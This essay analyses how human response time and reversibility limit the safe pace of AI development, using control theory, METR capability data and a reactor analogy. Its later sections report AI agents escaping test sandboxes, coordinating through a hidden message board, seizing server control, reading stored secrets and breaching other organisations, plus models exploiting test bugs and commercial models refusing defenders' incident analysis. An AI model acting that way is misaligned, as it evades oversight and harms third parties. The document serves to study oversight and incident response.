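# How reversibility and human response time limit the safe speed of AI development

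## The problem of development that outruns correction

Every complicated undertaking produces mistakes, and the safe speed of AI development is the fastest pace at which people can still find and undo them before the damage becomes permanent. That pace depends on how long people take to notice a mistake, decide what to do and act, and on how much of the damage they can reverse. A developer who can easily restore an earlier state can still correct a problem noticed late, but if restoring it is impossible, the developer has to notice the problem in time or avoid it altogether.

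### Slow controllers, fast machines

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised this problem in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that because people act slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He gave the example of a driver who sees danger but hits a wall before he can react.

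Wiener thought an off switch would not solve this, because the operator may not know when to use it. He compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner can stop the line at any time, but he may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

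Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is complete, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we want. People can repair a fast action if it is reversible, and can interrupt an irreversible one if it is slow, but an action that is both fast and irreversible has to be right the first time.

Wiener was mostly concerned with a single machine and its operator. Twenty years later, Collingridge (1980), in *The Social Control of Technology*, described a similar problem with whole technologies, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet tell which of its effects will need changing. By the time the effects are clear, other industries and habits have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge attributed this resistance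 to change to entrenchment, competition, long lead times and scale. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, defines control to include administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support, as well as technical skill.

Collingridge offered a remedy for the dilemma, although people often cite the dilemma as if it proved that nobody can govern technology. He had little hope of better prediction and proposed instead that people prefer decisions they can later reverse or correct. In later work he favoured trial and error in small steps, at a pace that human learning can match. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite him far more than they engage with him. This is a pity, because the remedy is the part with practical content. It makes the dilemma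 a matter of degree, since makers need to foresee less early on when a technology is easier to change later.

Delay in a feedback loop connects Wiener's driver with Collingridge's entrenched industries. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the fullest account of this mechanism in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018). The paper describes two kinds of gap that open as computers get faster. A "cybernetic gap" is a difference in speed between computation and whatever controls it. An "ethical gap" is a difference in speed between computation and the human world, where people work out what goals the machines ought to have.

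A boat has a cybernetic gap when its helmsman reacts too late. He corrects for where the bow was pointing some moments ago, so he oversteers, and the boat swings from side to side. If the system being controlled moves faster still, the controller loses track of it. Sandberg stressed that this loss can be abrupt, and that a controller that can no longer keep up may become worse than useless. A correction that fits an old state may push the wrong way in the new one.

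He applied the same reasoning to organisations. An empire cannot hold a province if its army takes longer to arrive than the rebels take to dig in, and an organisation is unlikely to cope with a challenge that evolves faster than its leaders can notice, understand and react to it. The problem is relative speed, since, as Sandberg pointed out, nothing changes if controller and process both speed up by the same factor. But some parts of control are hard to speed up. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which is just about enough time for a telephone call between governments, and about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. A faster computer also cannot supply evidence that has not arrived yet, which is why Sandberg called the Collingridge dilemma "partially cybernetic".

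### The argument from speed

None of this shows that AI in particular will outrun control. The research group AI Impacts has set out the case that it might, on a wiki page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) has four premises:

1. Advancing AI may produce very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
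2. Faster change leaves people less able to control what happens, because they need time to notice problems, foresee them and choose a response.
3. Events could become so fast that people have a negligible part in them.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it is likely to be bad by human lights.

The premise about rapid change covers several claims. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, or new AI systems may arrive faster than comparable inventions did. AI may also speed up social change or the invention of other things, such as weapons. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, so we can't predict how soon a chatbot's successor will appear from the fact that the chatbot answers in two seconds.

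It is hard to dispute that people need time to exercise control, but the fourth premise is more open to challenge. AI Impacts lists the objection that deliberate steering may have had little to do with civilisation's survival so far. That may be right, but even when nobody was steering, people carried out nearly every step themselves and could hesitate or refuse when a step was going badly. They have less opportunity to do so when machines carry out the steps.

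The third premise is the most open to doubt. It compares the speed of events with the speed of response, but the argument only supports the claim that events will speed up. As AI Impacts itself notes, AI may also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. If these speed up as much as events do, then by Sandberg's reasoning people keep control. Whether they will is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between detection, which software can do, and decisions, which people may want to keep for themselves. Even a weaker premise would be cause for worry, though, because people could take part in almost every step and still be too late for one that can't be reversed.

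Two more of the listed objections are that the argument would condemn a wide range of technologies and that a claim of human extinction carries a heavy burden of proof. Reversibility helps answer the first, because it distinguishes fast technologies whose failures people can repair from those whose failures they cannot. It does little to answer the second, but a case for matching the pace of development to people's ability to correct failures can rest on permanent losses well short of extinction. Claims about such losses carry a lighter burden of proof.

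### The stages of development and the parts of a response

AI development has five stages, which overlap in practice. In *training*, a developer's computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve, first on large collections of text and later on scored tasks. In *testing*, staff and sometimes outsiders measure what the model can do and how it behaves. In *internal use*, the developer's employees use the model for their work, sometimes for months before the public sees it. In *release*, the developer makes the model available to outsiders, either as a service on its own computers or as a file of weights that anyone can copy. Finally, developers use the model *to build its successors* by having it write code, launch experiments and monitor training runs.

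AI now does more than a marginal part of the research used to develop AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update published in November, estimates how often the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI still calls humans central to the process.

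The loop can also run quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) lists three unreleased models at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October. If it took two months to find a flaw in one of them, its successor might already exist by then, perhaps built with the flawed model's help.

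*Response time* is the time from the start of a problem to the moment a correction takes effect. It is the sum of three delays:

- *Detection delay* runs from the start of the problem until someone able to act knows of it.
- *Decision delay* runs from that knowledge until someone has chosen and authorised a response.
- *Correction delay* runs from the authorisation until the response takes effect.

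Suppose a coding model starts inserting a security flaw into its developer's software, and an engineer with the authority to act finds out eight weeks later. Managers take one week to agree on a fix, and the fix takes three weeks to reach every affected system. The response time is twelve weeks, but an organisation that counted from the engineer's discovery would record four. If a contractor spotted the flaw in week two but couldn't get anyone to listen, the detection delay would still be eight weeks, because it ends only when someone able to act finds out.

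*Reversibility* is the degree to which people can restore an earlier state, measured by the cost, speed and completeness of the restoration. A company that recovers a deleted database from yesterday's backup may do so cheaply and within an hour but permanently lose a day of records. Many steps also have a *reversal window*, the period in which people can still undo the step at acceptable cost. In these terms, Collingridge described technologies whose detection delay is longer than their reversal window.

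### How fast development moves

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that measuring the pace of AI progress matters because it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The best-known measure comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

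Before METR's latest revision, the doubling time for the time horizon of the leading models was about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. At that rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year. If a response to a problem took four months, the leading models would have twice the horizon by the time it took effect as they had when the problem began.

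METR published the revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models lag where success depends on judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

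The pace of AI development appears to be rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks in which a small team studied the company's internal data and interviewed staff. The Indian Express reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's estimate of the factor was 1.9, and its 95% confidence limits were 1.5 and 2.8. That estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

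The timing of that assessment is an example of detection delay. The speed-up dates from about October 2025, and the public received an independent estimate of it in November 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had by then already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI.)

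The doubling times seem more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's results are therefore a better guide to how much will change during a delay than to how close a model is to some dangerous level.

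Even a steady doubling may not represent steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. If he is right, "twice as capable" has no exact meaning, and a doubling time describes only the measure.

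Cheating is a newer difficulty. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to exploit bugs in the tests or use forbidden shortcuts. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of such attempts than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

The sharpest dissent comes from the writer Ramez Naam, who argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks favour tidy tasks which a computer can mark, and that real work inside OpenAI and Google shows far shorter horizons and slower growth. OpenAI's figures support his claim about shorter horizons, since agents that finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks have a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on that work. The figures give less support to his claim about slower growth, because the success rate on those tasks doubled in seven months.

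Naam's criticism is about how useful the systems are, and danger does not necessarily increase with usefulness. A model that fails at most day-long research projects may still be able to break into a computer network, and a doubling of task length may add no new danger. METR's plot therefore does not show how quickly the potential for harm doubles.

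## How much changes before a correction takes effect

How far a problem grows before anyone stops it depends on how the response time compares with the doubling time. Call the response time L and the doubling time D, and suppose that some measure of capability or hazard has the value x when the problem starts. After a time D the measure is 2x, after 2D it is 4x, and after any time t it is x times 2^(t/D). The correction takes effect when t equals L, so the measure has by then grown by a factor of

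overshoot = 2^(L/D)

If L is six months and the doubling time D is four months, the exponent is 1.5 and the overshoot is a factor of 2.8. If D falls to two months, the exponent rises to 3 and the overshoot to a factor of 8. Halving D squares the overshoot, so it affects slow organisations much more than quick ones. For example, an overshoot of 1.2 becomes 1.4, while an overshoot of 8 becomes 64.

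| Response time | Overshoot if D is 7 months | Overshoot if D is 4 months | Overshoot if D is 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |

The doubling time of METR's time horizon has already covered much of the range in this table. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* reports that it shortened from about 7 months to about 3.5. The commentary says this could be an artefact of METR's coding tasks, but notes that a broader index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. An organisation's overshoot would have risen from 1.8 to 3.3 over that change even though its response time stayed at six months. To keep the overshoot constant, it would have had to halve its response time.

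Because the three parts of the response time add up in the exponent, their effects multiply. The security flaw in the previous section's coding model took eight weeks to detect, one week to decide on and three weeks to correct. With a doubling time of four months, the measure grows by a factor of 1.38 during detection, 1.04 during the decision and 1.13 during correction, or 1.6 in all. Cutting the decision from a week to a day would barely change the total.

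Harm also accumulates before the correction takes effect. If a flaw does harm at a rate proportional to the measure, the total harm over the response time L is (D/ln 2) × (2^(L/D) − 1) times the initial rate. A flaw that lasts six months does six months' worth of harm at the initial rate if nothing grows, about 10.5 months' worth if D is four months, and about 20 months' worth if D is two months.

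### Periodic tests and shrinking doubling times

Testing at intervals lengthens the detection delay. If tests are T months apart, the next test comes T months after a problem that starts just after the previous one, and T/2 months on average after a problem that starts at a random moment. Quarterly tests can therefore add three months to L, which multiplies the overshoot by up to 1.7 when D is four months and by up to 2.8 when D is two. Running the test and writing up the results adds further delay.

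Tests can also miss problems. If each test catches the problem with probability p, the average wait is T × (1/p − 1/2), so quarterly tests that catch half of all problems take 4.5 months on average to find one. Each of these tests halves the chance that the problem is still undiscovered, but the measure grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) between tests. When D is four months, that factor is 1.7, and the expected overshoot stays finite. When D is two months, it is 2.8, and the expected overshoot has no upper limit for as long as the growth continues, because the few problems that escape many tests grow large enough to dominate the average. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that each test has a fresh chance of success, whereas a test with a blind spot will miss the same problem every time.

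A recent external review shows how long checking can take. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. A measure that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 1.9 in that time.

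These calculations treat the doubling time, D, as fixed during the response, but AI that helps to build its successors may shorten it. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez describes how each faster round leaves less time to verify that a model is safe before it helps to build the next one. If D falls steadily from four months to two over a six-month response, the overshoot is 4.2, compared with the 2.8 expected from the initial doubling time.

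### When a late correction makes things worse

A correction also has to be the right size, and people who act late tend to get the size wrong, like Sandberg's oversteering helmsman. Let x now be the distance between some quantity and its proper level, such as how much too lax the rules for AI systems are (or too strict, if x is negative). People close the gap in proportion to what they observe, but their actions take effect after a delay τ, which is the response time again:

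dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

The number k is the strength of the correction. If k is 0.1 per month, people remove a tenth of the observed gap each month. With no delay, the gap shrinks smoothly to zero however large k is. With a delay, the outcome depends on the product kτ:

- If kτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the gap closes without oscillation.
- Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the correction overshoots the target and comes back, in swings that get smaller.
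- Above π/2, each swing is larger than the one before.

The limits come from trying a solution of the form x = e^(λt), which works if λ = −k·e^(−λτ). Substituting z = −λτ gives z·e^(−z) = kτ. For real z, the left side is at most 1/e, reached at z = 1, so no solution decays without oscillating when kτ is above 1/e. Swings of constant size require λ to be purely imaginary. Setting λ = iω gives ω = k and ωτ = π/2, so kτ = π/2 and a full swing lasts four times the delay.

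With a delay of six months, people can remove at most 6% of the observed gap per month without causing any oscillation, and above 26% per month they make matters steadily worse. With a delay of two months, those limits rise to 18% and 79%. Longer delays therefore require weaker corrections, although people who know they are slow may want to compensate by acting forcefully.

Overcorrection could make AI policy wrong nearly all the time, even if every decision fits the evidence available when it is made. For example, a model causes a serious accident, and a year later a government imposes strict rules designed for that model. By then developers have fixed the fault, and the rules mostly obstruct harmless products. Companies complain, researchers move abroad, and legislators collect evidence that regulation does more harm than good. A year after that, they repeal the rules, just as a new generation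 of models arrives that needs them.

The equation assumes that the gap stays put when people leave it alone. A gap that grows by itself is harder to control. Adding growth with a doubling time D gives

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ), where a = ln 2/D

By a standard result in control theory, no value of k can stabilise this system once the delay τ reaches 1/a, which is about 1.44 times D. The delay must therefore be shorter than about 5.8 months if D is four months and 2.9 months if D is two, so a six-month response is too slow in both cases. This limit applies to people who adjust in proportion to what they last observed, but not to those who can accurately forecast where the system will be when their correction arrives, or who stop the growth altogether.

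### What a nuclear reactor can and cannot teach

A nuclear reactor contains a growth process that engineers can control only because a small part of it is slow. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. Let M be the average number of further splittings that each one causes. At M = 1 the power is steady. At M = 1.001 it grows by 0.1% per generation, and in a typical water-cooled reactor a generation of fast-arriving ("prompt") neutrons lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second. The growth time, in which power rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), would then be

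generation time / (M − 1) = 0.0001 s / 0.001 = 0.1 s

No operator could respond in time, and neither could motor-driven control rods. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 arrive late, because they come from decaying fragments of the split nuclei, on average some 12.5 seconds after the splitting. As long as the excess M − 1 is smaller than this delayed share, the chain reaction cannot grow without the late neutrons and has to wait for them. With ρ for the excess, β for the delayed share and λ for the fragments' decay rate (0.08 per second), the growth time is approximately

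(β − ρ)/(λρ) = (0.0065 − 0.001)/(0.08 × 0.001) ≈ 69 s

Suppose the control system takes five seconds to respond. With a growth time of 69 seconds, power rises by 8% in that time. With a growth time of 0.1 seconds, the formula has power growing by a factor of about 5 × 10^21, so the reactor would destroy itself long before the control system responded.

This margin ends abruptly when the excess exceeds the delayed share, because the prompt neutrons then sustain the growth by themselves. At an excess of 0.75%, the growth time is back to a tenth of a second. A 7.5-fold increase in the excess has shortened the growth time about 700-fold, leaving operators too little time to respond.

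Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this example to self-improving AI in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and returned to it in a 2025 book with Nate Soares. His central quantity was the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from using the improvements it already has. That return corresponds to M, and the slow steps of AI research, such as human judgement, long experiments and chip manufacturing, correspond to the delayed neutrons. Human judgement still slows the self-improvement loop at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions.

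AI development differs from a reactor in several ways, some of which make AI look worse. The share of delayed neutrons is fixed for a given fuel, but AI developers are trying to automate their own slow steps, which is like removing the delayed neutrons while the reactor runs. Reactor operators can also lower the power by inserting control rods, but once researchers around the world know a method that works, nobody can take that knowledge back.

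Research, however, often gets harder as it advances, so each improvement may contribute less to the next. A reactor's growth does not slow for this reason, because later fissions are no harder to cause than earlier ones. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself may still have a large effect, just as a reactor with M below 1 multiplies the neutrons from an outside source without running away.

The most basic problem with the reactor comparison is that nobody has measured the equivalents of M, β and λ for AI research, or shown that it has a sharp threshold at all. Engineers know the reactor's values precisely enough to calculate the danger point before they approach it. The reactor example shows that a safe response time can become useless very quickly, but not whether AI is near such a point.

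### Calculating how much delay a system can survive

Engineers of autonomous machines can sometimes work out the longest tolerable delay in advance. A "shield" is a program that checks a controller's proposed actions and overrides unsafe ones. Classical shields are designed for cases where the machine's current state is known. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Graz University of Technology, 2025) extends the method to shields that receive observations late.

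The method treats safety as a game between the shield and the environment. A program starts from the states that count as failures, such as a collision, and works backwards to find every state from which the environment can force a failure whatever the shield does. The remaining states are safe for a shield with instant information. The program then repeats the calculation for a delay of one step. Fewer states are safe with this delay, because the shield has to pick an action that is safe in every state the machine may have reached since the last observation. Repeating the calculation for longer delays shows, for each state, the longest delay at which the shield can still guarantee safety. When the shield has to override the controller, it can choose the safe action that leads to the states that tolerate the longest delay.

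For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 7.5 metres per second every second, needs 15 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, braking must begin within one second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 26.7 metres to stop, so braking must begin within a sixth of a second. A one-third increase in speed therefore cuts the available time by five-sixths.

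Cano Córdoba tested delay-resilient shields on a grid of squares and in a driving simulator. Both have known states and rules, and a shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model used to build it. An AI developer has no complete list of the states its systems could reach or of those that lead to disaster, so it can't compute a maximum safe delay. It can still favor situations that leave more time to react and ask how long a delay each situation allows. The answer to that question also bears on where to set alarms.

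### Why a lag need not mean danger

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution against assuming, as the argument so far has, that the hazard grows while people are responding. Their analysis of how AI safeguards could fail, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compares the time between important changes to AI systems with the time people need to assess a change and respond to it. If the time between changes is shorter, control lags. But the lag alone does not show that the gap between capability and control is widening, or that any safeguard has failed, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, and a developer can postpone deployment until a response is ready.

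One of their examples is read-only access to a database, which prevents a model from altering records directly and still does so when a more capable model replaces it. They add that the gap between capability and control may widen for some time and stay within an acceptable margin, and that it may already be unsafe even if it is constant. They concede that capability and control have no common scale, so "gap" is a figure of speech for now.

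This is all correct, and the same qualification applies to the overshoot formula. An eightfold increase does no harm if the hazard started at a hundredth of the dangerous level. Unlike a comparison of intervals alone, the formula gives an estimate of how much margin the delay will use up, but someone then has to show that the margin exists.

Postponing deployment is a weaker answer because it prevents only harms that begin with deployment. Anthropic's recent speed-up came from unreleased models that its own staff use, according to The Indian Express. Delaying their release would not affect that use. Sienicki and Sienicki say that repeated lag becomes worrying when developers deploy consequential changes before anyone can assess or constrain the effects, and they would apply the same test to changes to internal systems. METR's review of the July models fits their account well because the outside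 check came late and the risk was low anyway.

### Does hazard follow adoption?

A more far-reaching objection is that D describes the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguishes between inventing methods, making products and spreading them through society, each of which has its own pace. In Narayanan's slides on the same thesis, for example, language models are the invention, AI code editors are the product, and individuals creating simple apps are early adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail capability by decades in uses where mistakes endanger people, because institutions and regulators limit how fast such uses can spread.

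If hazard grows with adoption, the formula should use the doubling time of AI's use in dangerous settings. If that doubling time is two years, a six-month response gives an overshoot of only 1.2, however fast benchmark scores improve. Hospitals and power companies would then have time to correct their mistakes, and the case for slowing development would be much weaker.

The reply *AI is not normal technology* grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. A slow start is indeed poor evidence about later speed, since exponential growth also starts slowly. However, the reply doesn't call for slowing down. It argues that the West must not hold back its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack.

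A better answer is that some hazards need very little adoption. One group of attackers with a capable model can damage systems whose owners have never used AI. AI developers also adopt new models almost immediately, since they use them internally before release. So the objection holds for harms that grow with the number of users, such as medical errors, but not for theft, sabotage or the automation of AI research. An estimate of safe speed needs a separate doubling time for each kind of hazard.

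### Is AI research speeding up?

For hazards that do follow capability, how much changes before a correction takes effect depends heavily on whether AI is now shortening D. The main evidence that it is comes from METR's autumn report on Anthropic, which found progress about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Infobae, METR's overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks and allows for anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it.

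That guess is uncertain, because progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). METR also thinks factors other than AI assistance probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

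In informal polls, Anthropic employees put their own productivity at up to 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company as much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day but calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

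The measured speed-up also depends on which models one counts. As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is hard to sustain once the unreleased models are counted. METR acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast, and that its index favours tasks with easily checked answers. The estimate could also prove too low if further automation speeds up progress again. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

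In September, before METR reported, Naam argued against an explosion in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. He estimated that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He relied on OpenAI's records of its own research, in which models completed tasks of about 15 minutes without help 80% of the time. Benchmarks would have suggested tasks of four hours or more. He also noted that Anthropic's chart of AI's role in its research shows AI collaborating on or leading over 90% of the work, but no case of AI completing a research task entirely alone.

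The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas give a second reason for doubt. In work that Noahpinion summarises in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it takes more resources than the last. They conclude that new ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer who writes on AI, replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. His argument depends on how much of AI research provides quick, clear feedback, as a proof does, and Naam thinks that much of it does not.

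METR and Naam disagree less than they seem to. Naam argues that AI research will not keep accelerating on its own, and METR estimates that it now goes about twice as fast. Both can be right, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of the people who work with it. Naam, who had only public data, did not find the overall acceleration that METR later reported. METR had better data but could not publish most of it, so its estimate deserves more weight than Naam's on this point, but less than a finding that others could check.

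Overshoot grows whenever the doubling time shortens, even without an explosion. Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that every five points on its capability index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that holds, the doubling time halves when the index rises twice as fast. Suppose the doubling time was four months before the speed-up and people need six months to respond. With no acceleration, the overshoot is 2.8. METR's central estimate of twice the old pace raises it to 8, and its range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace gives 3.9 to 23.

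## How long it takes to notice, decide and act

The six-month response time in the last section's examples was an assumption. Few measured response times are available, because an organisation has to work out when a problem began and then be willing to publish how its staff responded. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such accounts in the summer of 2026, after finding that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

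### The Hugging Face breach, step by step

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment that should have had no route to the internet. Agents found a way out, went looking for the test's answers and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. OpenAI later published a technical report that times many of the events to the minute. When a problem like this leaves a trace, someone has to notice it, find the cause, decide what to do, do it and check that it worked.

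The earliest known trace is a file that an agent wrote on 20 April to an internal server that supplied software packages. On 12 May, an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and agents gradually began using the server as a message board. By 26 May, they were using it to reach the internet. The agents had permission to use the server and held OpenAI's credentials for it, so their messages were mixed in with ordinary traffic.

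Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. About six weeks later, in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

The agents gained administrator control of the server on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the alarm to the cyberattack test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Responders discovered that the agents had administrator control only on 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded the server and caused an outage. They took the server offline the same day.

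Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI noticed the one on 27 June but did not act on it. Stopping a test causes obvious disruption that day, while the harm from letting it run can only be guessed, and nobody had settled in advance which model behaviour should count as an emergency. OpenAI has since conceded that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Under a new rule that reverses the default, the staff it alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

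The correction of 5 July did not last. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the routes the agents had used and resumed its cyberattack tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again by another route. Some of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was open. The repair had left this model in use, although it had learned to look for other ways out. The agents soon built a second message board.

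Attribution was slow in July because each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it but not who, and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alarm about internal systems led OpenAI's staff back to the test, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because an attacker had used them.

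The alarm on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of an underlying machine. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the responsible family of models. They then looked for leftover copies, found another version of the model still in use, and shut it down six days later, on 29 July.

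None of this helped Hugging Face, where the intrusion had already ended on 13 July. The company estimates in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems. Rob T. Lee of SANS, a security training institute, writes that the early probes individually fell below the thresholds for escalation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack came to light only when software correlated many weak signals. The attack also fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

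Hugging Face's investigators then asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The investigators had not planned for this, and switched to an open-weight model they could run themselves. SANS's Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, advises companies to test such a model before they need one.

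The dates of OpenAI's response come from OpenAI itself. METR (2026) independently investigated the agents' behaviour, mostly for the week of 7 to 13 July, but its scope did not include OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI had a reason to present its response favourably, but its account includes the advice of 27 June, which does not reflect well on the company.

### The other incidents of 2026

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyberattack tests for similar incidents, and stopped all such tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by 24 July the search had found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access,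 but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. In the most serious case, a model had obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's production data.

A response can be much faster when it doesn't depend on the developer. In one of the three incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software registry. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic learned of the incident only from its July search.

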